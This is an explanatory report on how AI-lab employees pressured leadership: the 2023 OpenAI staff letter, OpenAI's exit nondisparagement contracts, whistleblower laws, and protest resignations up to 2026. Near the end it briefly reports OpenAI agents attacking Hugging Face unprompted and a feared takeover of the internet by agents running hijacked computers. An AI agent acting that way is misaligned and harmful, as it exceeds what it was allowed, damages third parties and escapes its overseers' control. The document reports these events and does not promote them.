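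The running count of signatures therefore showed both the board and the employees how many people might leave. Someone who saw 500 names on Monday morning and 700 by the evening had good reason to fear being left behind at a company where nobody else wanted to work. The resignations on Friday and Sunday also strengthened the threat, because those people quit before anyone could be sure of a job at Microsoft.

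### How many would really have gone

Soon after Altman's return, several current and former employees told Business Insider that they had never wanted to move to Microsoft. One called it the slowest of the big companies. A former employee who was still in touch with the staff described the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

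Admitting that you would rather not leave is different from admitting that you were bluffing. Almost everyone who threatens to leave would rather get what they are asking for, including the employee in the table. Only those who would have stayed after a refusal were bluffing. Reluctance to work at Microsoft makes bluffing more likely, but it doesn't show that the signatories would have stayed at a collapsing OpenAI.

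It is also hard to know how much weight to give a few anonymous people who spoke after the danger had passed, when it was easy to say they had never meant to quit. Even if only a third of the 745 signatories were sincere, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, roughly a third of its staff. The board couldn't have saved the company just by realising that most signatories were bluffing.

Some employees may have signed under pressure. Sohail's summary mentions some who felt pressed to sign, and Toner said in May 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman, though she was on the losing side and gave no numbers. A long public list normally protects the people on it, but once 97% of the staff had signed, the few who hadn't were easy to identify, and they might soon be working for Altman, whose return they hadn't supported.

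Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't sign. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, he thought the board should resign but objected to details of the letter, in particular that it didn't call for the new board to be independent. He too described pressure to sign. The letter did ask for "lead independent directors", so he may have doubted how independent of Altman they would be. Mowshowitz adds that a large share of those who didn't sign had left six months later, and says the reason could have been retaliation or disagreement with the company's direction. By the published counts, only about 20 to 30 people hadn't signed, so even a handful of departures would have been a large share.

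### What changed the directors' minds

The directors seem to have been willing to let people leave. On the night of Sunday to Monday, Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want Altman in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level or better AI that OpenAI was trying to build. This was her impression during the dispute, and she was on Altman's side by then.

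Sutskever's deposition also supports this. He recalled a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, he recalled, answered that it would be consistent with the mission. If a nonprofit exists to make AI safe, and its directors think the company has become a danger under its chief executive, they may prefer no company to that one. In Clark and colleagues' terms, such a board is autonomous, and even a sincere threat to quit won't change its decision.

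Yet these directors gave way within two days of the letter. The order of events suggests the threat mattered. Investors had been pressing the directors since Saturday, but on Sunday the directors turned them down and hired Shear. Microsoft offered jobs and the staff published their letter only after that. Early on Monday Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". When Scott asked whether it was for real this time, she said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed.

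The other three directors were still a majority without Sutskever, but they had lost the support of the only director who worked at OpenAI, who was also the scientist best placed to lead any staff who stayed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives had separately told the board that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. A small board with a chief executive hired the day before would have struggled to run the company without its managers.

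The board may also have been close to giving up anyway. If The Verge was right, the directors had agreed in principle on Saturday to resign, well before the letter. Scott's question shows that Microsoft had heard similar news before. The letter may only have settled an argument the directors were still having among themselves.

We also cannot separate the staff's threat from Microsoft's role, because the letter depended on Microsoft's offer. Microsoft had its own reasons to want Altman back at OpenAI. It had built OpenAI's models into its office software and sold access to them through its cloud business, and it could have lost part of its investment if the staff left, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on the Monday. Hiring the whole company might also have drawn attention from competition regulators. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from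 starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. He could do that by hiring everyone or by getting Altman reinstated, and the job offer made reinstatement more likely.

If the staff had wanted something that investors opposed, such as a six-month delay to a new model, Microsoft would have had little reason to promise them all jobs, and they might have put their own share sale at risk instead of saving it. The events of November 2023 don't show whether as many would have signed in that case, or whether a board would have given way. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so even for this dispute the number who would have left is a guess.

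### A rescue, or a defeat for the mission

Many supporters of the letter saw it as a way to stop the board from destroying the company. The directors had dismissed a successful chief executive, told the staff almost nothing about why, and appointed two interim replacements in a weekend. They had also discussed handing the company's leadership to a rival. Employees had no good way to judge whether the dismissal was justified, and the directors seemed unable or unwilling to defend it.

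Both senior figures who changed sides later said that the company's survival had been at stake. Sutskever said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. He had also testified that he wasn't concerned about losing his equity that weekend. Murati said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

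This defence is partly circular. OpenAI was in danger largely because its employees were threatening to leave, and the signatories could have removed much of the danger by agreeing to work under Shear. But each signatory controlled only their own decision, and for someone who expected the rest to leave, the danger was real whatever its cause. Four important people had already resigned on the day of the dismissal.

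Critics of the letter think the staff defeated the one body whose job was to put the mission above profit. The day after the deal was announced, Fortune (2023) concluded that it "looks like the money won" and expected OpenAI to move further from its safety-first roots. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". OpenAI had a nonprofit board so that people with a financial interest couldn't overrule it, but its employees had a financial interest and were able to overrule the board.

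The directors' complaints also look more substantial now than they did then. Toner testified that they had acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. In 2024 she said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In April 2026 the New Yorker described about 70 pages of messages and other documents that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board, including claims that Altman had misrepresented safety matters. Altman denies being dishonest and testified that he considers himself an "honest and trustworthy businessperson".

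Safety was not everyone's concern, though. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, testified that her criticisms of Altman were "completely management related". The tender offer is a plausible motive, but we can't infer from it why any particular person signed. Employees could want the money and also sincerely believe that OpenAI, with Altman in charge, was the best way to build AI safely. We can't tell from a few anonymous quotations which reason mattered more to some 745 people.

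Both accounts fit the events and can both be true. The rescue account is right that the directors gave employees little reason to support them. But the letter is poor evidence that well-informed researchers had examined the board's case and found it weak, because most signatories had never seen the memo. The two who knew most about it were Sutskever, who wrote it, and Murati, who supplied the screenshots. Toner testified that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much she had contributed to the decision. If she had told them on Friday evening, some might have thought differently about signing on Monday.

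Current and former leaders were also involved in the letter, so it was not entirely a spontaneous staff protest. Murati was the most senior executive still at the company when it began to circulate, and Altman was asking her when to send it. The New Yorker also reported that he had gathered advisers at his home to plan his return, including the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. An employee whose manager and former chief executive both want them to sign is in a different position from one who organises a petition against management.

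### What the board could do afterwards

The staff didn't get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo stayed and Altman and Brockman had to give up their board seats. The nonprofit kept formal control, and the new directors could still legally dismiss the chief executive. But the people they were supposed to oversee had helped choose them. In a group text that month, Altman, Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed candidates for the board. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire.

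In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation that Altman had agreed to. It found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI published no written report, which disappointed many employees and executives who had expected one, according to the New Yorker. Sutskever left the company that May, and Murati left a few months later.

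Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, writes that the nonprofit's new directors are pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors, and sees little chance of another sudden dismissal. Any director who considered one would have to expect another letter. The board could prepare better than it did in 2023 by securing the support of senior managers and the main investor beforehand and giving the staff its reasons on the first day. This would make a dismissal easier, but seeking that support would also give managers and investors an informal veto over a board that has a duty to act independently of both.

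## What OpenAI's exit contracts revealed about the price of leaving

The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023 could have started at Microsoft within days. A colleague who resigned alone a few months later could also work anywhere, but usually couldn't say why they had left. From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they might lose equity they had already earned if they refused. They also had to keep the promise secret, and few outsiders knew about it until the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described it in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published in Vox on May 17, 2024.

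The contract didn't stop anyone from joining a rival, but it could make it very expensive to leave and then speak.

### What a leaver had to sign

Staff held their equity through a holding company, Aestas, LLC (2023). Under its company agreement, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release, or the company would cut their units to zero, including vested ones.

A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened on the job, and employers often pay severance to get one. The Aestas agreement let the company choose the wording of the release, so people who accepted units when they joined couldn't know what they would have to sign to keep them.

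The General Release that OpenAI (2024) used that year restricted what employees could say as well as whether they could sue. In paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The paragraph has no end date and no exception for true statements. It also covers criticism of the company's directors, officers, investors and staff. Employees kept the rights that the law doesn't let people sign away, such as organising with colleagues over working conditions. But they also agreed not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its current or prospective employees, so a researcher who urged former colleagues to resign might have broken the contract.

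In paragraph 10, the employee promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people talked. In paragraph 11, they agreed that OpenAI could take back their equity if it proved a breach, and could make them pay its legal costs. Disputes would go to an arbitrator instead of a court, so they probably would not have made the contract public either.

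In return, the employee could keep the units that had already vested, which most people would have thought the employee already owned. OpenAI offered no severance pay or new shares. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The offer also expired quickly. The Aestas agreement gave departing employees 60 days, but the General Release became void unless they signed it within seven. That left little time to find a lawyer and have them read a company agreement of more than 50 pages. When one former employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

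Most people signed, but when one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned him that he couldn't take part in future tender offers. The Aestas agreement let the company decide who could sell, how much and when. As Vox pointed out, this threat was nearly as strong as cancellation, because he had no other practical way to turn the units into money, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

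OpenAI already treated former employees worse in these sales. CNBC (2024) reported that in at least two of them, a former employee could sell up to $2 million of units, while a current employee could sell up to $10 million. It also reported that former employees typically had to wait months longer to sell. According to Goldman, the company had also penalised people who joined competitors. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, which can be true even if they couldn't sell as much.

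The company could also buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". This worried former employees, who had been required to tell the tax authorities that the units were worth $0 when they received them. OpenAI said it had never bought anyone out at that price.

The typical $2 million equity package came on top of a base salary of $300,000, according to Business Insider. Suppose it vests evenly over four years and the price of the units doesn't change:

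| Employee leaves after | Loss if they sign | Loss if they refuse | Price of being free to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.5 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| 2 years | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| 3 years | $0.5 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| 4 years | Nothing | $2 million | $2 million |

The longer employees stay, the less unvested equity they lose by leaving, but the exit contract added a cost that grew with time at the company. The people who had been there longest, and probably knew most, therefore had the most to lose by talking.

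### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo says Altman seemed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would build AGI responsibly. This fits Hirschman's theory that loyal members tend to voice their concerns before they leave.

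Kokotajlo and his wife decided that he wouldn't sign. In an online discussion started by simeon_c, he wrote that the equity would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME later put it at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family expected to be left with about $350,000. He said he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still not completely free to speak, because he had accepted a duty of confidentiality when he joined.

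Everyone who signed the contract had promised to keep it secret, but Kokotajlo had not signed, so he could describe what OpenAI had asked of him. Other former employees then gave Piper documents. OpenAI later restored Kokotajlo's equity, according to Mowshowitz's summary of an article by Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo for free.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who hadn't signed the staff letter of November 2023, also turned down an exit agreement. He says OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his first equity was due to vest, then offered him close to $1 million of that equity, which he didn't yet own, if he signed.

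### The apology, and who knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't cancel it if someone refused to sign. People close to the company told her that this was a change of policy. When she asked about this, a spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality". On May 18 Altman apologised. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any of the company's documents, and that he hadn't known about it but should have.

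Four days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement on April 10, 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. But he had signed an exit letter stating that departing employees must sign a release to keep their vested units. The General Release carried the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

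Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the clause. His signature is weaker evidence than Gizmodo implied, since chief executives sign long agreements they haven't read, and the clause is on page 51. It is harder to believe that nobody senior knew, because OpenAI's representatives were citing the threat to departing employees, and the company issued papers with the same terms as late as April 29, after Kwon's team had noticed them.

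On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It was releasing most of them from the nondisparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that in June the company gave current and former employees the same sales limits in tender offers.

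Outsiders could not easily tell which former employees OpenAI had released from their nondisparagement agreements. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, got an email releasing him from the nondisparagement term but not from the duty to keep it secret, so he asked permission before mentioning either. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon afterwards, invited former staff to declare publicly that they were free of such terms, so that readers could draw conclusions about those who didn't. In some emails, OpenAI said only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Piper, who had kept in touch with about half a dozen former employees, was still confident that the company had withdrawn the contract widely.

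OpenAI ended the practice after a week of publicity, having kept it through five years of private objections. Kwon's team may have been about to fix it anyway, but the company was also competing for staff, and the news made its equity less attractive. One employee who resigned in June wrote on OpenAI's internal messaging system that their trust in the leadership was "completely broken". Ravi Parikh, a technology entrepreneur, publicly warned job applicants that $1 million of equity in OpenAI was worth far less than the same amount in Anthropic, partly because OpenAI controlled who could sell. A lab that has to recruit every month can't easily ignore such warnings. But we can't separate their effect from that of the bad press or the risk of lawsuits, because they all came at once.

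The researcher Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and posted the next morning that frontier labs were overvalued. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho still holds about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, which he can't sell until some time after the company lists on the stock market. Under the 2024 contract, a post like that could have put his shares at risk. But Ho was criticising valuations across the industry, so his case is little evidence of how OpenAI would treat someone who accused it of neglecting safety.

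### Exit without an explanation

Exit in Hirschman's sense needs no explanation, but OpenAI's contract made it expensive to give one.

Colleagues who stayed saw a polite goodbye message and had to guess why the person had left. Many didn't know the contract existed, so they had no reason to think the silence meant anything. If ten people leave over the same worry and none can say so, they look like ten people who found better jobs. Unlike the open departures from East Germany, silent ones do little to show unhappy colleagues that others are unhappy too.

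The nonprofit's board had a similar problem. Its directors could have asked former employees what was wrong, but it isn't clear whether a director counted as a "third party" under paragraph 14, and a former employee with $2 million at stake had little reason to find out. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI security researcher, wrote in June 2024 that he had wondered during the board dispute why so few former employees spoke up. He had blamed mostly social pressure, but now thought the agreements were a bigger factor. If he is right, the staff deciding whether to sign the letter supporting Altman didn't hear from some of the people best able to argue against it.

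The contract also weakened a threat to quit. In the game described earlier, the lab gives way only if it would lose more than 1, the value of the disputed decision, when the researcher leaves. Suppose a researcher who left and explained why would set the lab back 0.8 in lost work and 0.4 in lost reputation, for a total of 1.2. The lab would then give way. If it can count on the researcher to leave quietly, it expects to lose only 0.8 and goes ahead with the decision.

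Not everyone who signed thinks the threat to their equity kept them quiet. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, a group that tests AI models, says financial penalties never affected her decisions. She had assumed the contract didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements do more to discourage criticism of labs, since most of what an insider could criticise is confidential. Researchers also worry that a lab will stop collaborating with them or make life harder for their friends there, and many would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Barnes had sold her units in 2023, so she had less to lose than most, but her explanation fits what happened after May 2024, when hundreds of people were free to criticise OpenAI and few did so in any detail.

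### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously, according to TIME. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, because the labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

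- The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- Current and former employees will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- The company will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
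- The company won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the request to protect staff who published confidential information was a serious mistake. He argued that lab leaders had long let staff voice worries about AI in public, trusting them to keep the company's secrets. If safety researchers reserved the right to break that trust on their own judgement, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The researchers would then lose some of their influence inside the company in exchange for a right they might never use.

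Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She wrote that colleagues had invited her into discussions about launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example doesn't quite answer Achiam, since he was worried about leaks and she was describing objections raised in those discussions. But it suggests that a lab can give researchers a say in launches without expecting them to go along with every one.

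Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group had made few specific allegations. Its members may still have been bound by confidentiality agreements, or they may have had a general worry and no particular incident to report.

The letter had no legal force. OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but she did not accept the letter's principles. The company had already dropped its nondisparagement terms. Lawmakers have since taken up parts of the letter's request for safe ways to report concerns.

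### What the law protects

In July 2024, news emerged that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. Companies, including privately held ones, may not hinder people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to SEC rewards for useful tips.

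The 2024 General Release partly supports this complaint. Paragraph 12 barred the employee from disclosing confidential information without the chief operating officer's written consent. But paragraph 5 allowed them to give information to state or federal agencies, though they gave up any money an agency might recover on their behalf. The complaint also concerned other agreements. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make disclosures. No SEC case against the company over these contracts has become public. The SEC's rule is about securities law, so it would help a researcher who thinks a lab has misled investors about safety but do little for one who thinks a lawful launch is dangerous.

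California's SB 53 comes closer to what the signatories wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Frontier developers may not stop covered employees from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

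These developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, had complained that an employee who saw a lab break its own safety commitments could report it only to the lab. Such a breach may now violate state law, in which case a covered employee can report it to the attorney general.

However, SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a lab skips a test that its published framework requires, so that it can release a model sooner. SB 53 protects a safety researcher who reports this to the attorney general. A colleague who trains the model doesn't have the same protection, although California's general whistleblower law may help. If the framework never mentioned the test, SB 53 protects the safety researcher only with reasonable cause to believe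 that the lab is creating a catastrophic danger. Neither employee can rely on SB 53 if they go to a newspaper.

A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect more people. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office blamed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging AI staff from going to the government. The bill would cover contractors, as well as current and former employees in any job. They could report security flaws, violations of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger wasn't illegal.

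Under the bill, staff could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Employers couldn't use a contract to make staff give up these rights or settle such disputes in arbitration. This would matter at OpenAI, where an undated agreement for job applicants sends whistleblowing and retaliation claims to the company's arbitration process. Like SB 53, the bill would not protect someone who went to the press.

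In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate's health, education and labour committee to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later, the bill was still with that committee. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters in Congress will have to introduce it again.

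## What followed when researchers resigned in protest

OpenAI released most of its former employees from their nondisparagement terms in May 2024. Since then, several researchers have resigned from frontier labs in protest, publicly citing their employer's conduct as a reason. After leaving, they could influence the lab only through other people or by taking their skills to a rival they trusted more.

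The departure with the largest consequences came earlier and involved almost no public protest.

### The group that left to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned at the end of 2020, and a group of colleagues left with him or soon afterwards. When Amodei left, OpenAI announced that the group was planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which has presented itself ever since as the more safety-minded company, as Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

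Amodei explained his departure more fully in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. There may have been private disputes beforehand, but the group made no public demand that OpenAI could have met to keep them.

OpenAI lost several of the people who had built GPT-3, its best language model at the time, but it kept selling access to the model and released ChatGPT less than two years later. The departures don't seem to have made OpenAI more cautious, but they did give researchers who stayed and later became unhappy the option of moving to a company that did the same kind of work and had a better reputation for safety.

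### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise didn't cover later purchases, so if OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total.

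Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team never got that much and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike gave his reasons on May 17, the day Piper exposed OpenAI's exit contract. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

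Leike's case most closely matches the game described earlier, in which a researcher objects, the lab refuses and the researcher leaves. His team had asked for something specific that managers could have granted. Nobody outside the lab knows whether he warned them he would quit over it.

Sutskever left on friendlier terms, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build only a safe superintelligent system and to protect that work from short-term commercial pressure. The plan suggests he disagreed with OpenAI's approach, but he mentioned no disagreement in his farewell, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the exit contract had influenced what he wrote.

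Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company nevertheless broke up the superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other groups. On May 28 it set up a board committee on safety and security, and Leike announced the same day that he was joining Anthropic to continue his research. The committee may have been partly a response to Leike, but OpenAI was also dealing with the row over its contracts that month.

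### Two exits in one week

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 after two years as a researcher. In a New York Times essay reported by CNN, she objected to the company's advertising strategy. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and she worried about how it might manipulate them. She was criticising a specific decision that OpenAI could have reversed, but the company went ahead with advertising.

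In the same week, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises, and that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to pursue poetry and "courageous speech", according to NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma*. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* reports that he didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular failure, and that many commentators guessed that compromises on safety had driven him out. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

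### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

Reports disagree about the day Coxon announced his resignation. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) says Monday, and *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) implies the same. Huamani says Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* says late Tuesday. Each post's ID on X encodes the time it was posted, and the ID of Coxon's first post gives 12:04 a.m. UTC on September 9, or 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco. That was two days after OpenAI's chief scientist issued a public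 warning and four days before Amodei called for a slower pace.

Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they had to get there first because no rival would act as responsibly. In one post he suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also urged other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions".

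He is not known to have demanded anything of Anthropic before leaving, and the company couldn't have ended the race on its own. He also didn't describe a particular safety failure there. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity would have vested, so he gave up his entire grant. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic. He kept his OpenAI equity, but he had criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

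Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). More unusually, people who still worked at the labs publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He agreed with Coxon that staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

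Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He and Hubinger confirmed Coxon's account of what insiders believed and how inadequate their methods were. But Hubinger's remark that Anthropic was trying its best is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly.

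These replies helped create the common knowledge that a joint threat needs. paddo notes that Mowshowitz called them a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private view once they see others doing so. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, described the sentiment as common among her peers. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that her colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% higher chance of survival, and expected many others in the industry would too.

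Thomas's offer depends on the sacrifice making a difference, and resigning alone might not make one. None of the people who wrote these posts threatened in them to follow Coxon.

### What else could have moved Amodei and Altman

On Friday, September 11, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing AI development alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. On Saturday, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models. He committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside specialists with continuing access much like an employee's. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that they could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Also on Saturday, Altman promised the same kind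 of access at OpenAI.

On Sunday Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They still disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training.

Two chief executives acted within a week of one resignation, but Amodei gave other reasons for acting. One was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

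Before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some evaluations. OpenAI had also paused parts of its frontier-model development. Staff across the labs had petitioned in July for ways to slow the field down. On Sunday, September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. By Tuesday evening, Coxon was adding to an argument that senior people had already begun to make in public.

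Amodei may also have started his essay before Coxon left. paddo describes a coordinated launch involving four chief executives in one news cycle, which would have been hard to organise from scratch in four days.

The coming share listings are another possible motive. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to list when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A common limit on speed could help Anthropic keep its lead. But the planned listing may also have made the resignation more effective, because a company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to answer an accusation that more than 100 million people have seen. Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list in mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

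In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Lambert connects these causes. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and argues that the Hugging Face incident and AI's scientific breakthroughs had since dried the ground out. This would explain why similar warnings from Leike and Sharma drew so much less attention. On this view, Coxon's resignation depended on the incidents for its effect, though it may also have taken someone like Coxon to make the wider public notice them.

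The resignation probably affected when and how prominently the two men made their promises more than what they promised. Coxon isn't known to have proposed embedded evaluators, and neither company accepted a ban. According to Nolan's report on the resignation, OpenAI began on August 28 to train a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, so that training was already under way when the talk of slowing down came.

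The promise also looked weaker once OpenAI filled in the details. On September 23 Altman was still telling the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

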